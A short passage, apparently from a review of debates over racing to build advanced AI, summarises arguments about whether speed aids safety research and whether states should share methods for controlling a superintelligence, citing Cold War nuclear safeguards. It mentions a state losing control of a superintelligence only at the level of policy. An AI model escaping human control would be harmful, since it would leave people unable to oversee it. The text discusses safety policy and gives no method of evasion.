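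Supporters and critics of racing also disagree about how to make AI safe. Some supporters think safety research depends on having the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing down would delay the solution as well as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but reply that agreements, laws and public debate need time that faster AI cannot provide. Supporters might answer that cooperation with Beijing also takes time, and could take longer than the companies need to build a superintelligence.

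Supporters and opponents of a national project could both accept sharing its safety research with rival states. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns how to control one has a reason to share the method. Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Officials on a national project would have to separate methods for controlling AI from methods for making it more powerful, and the two often overlap.
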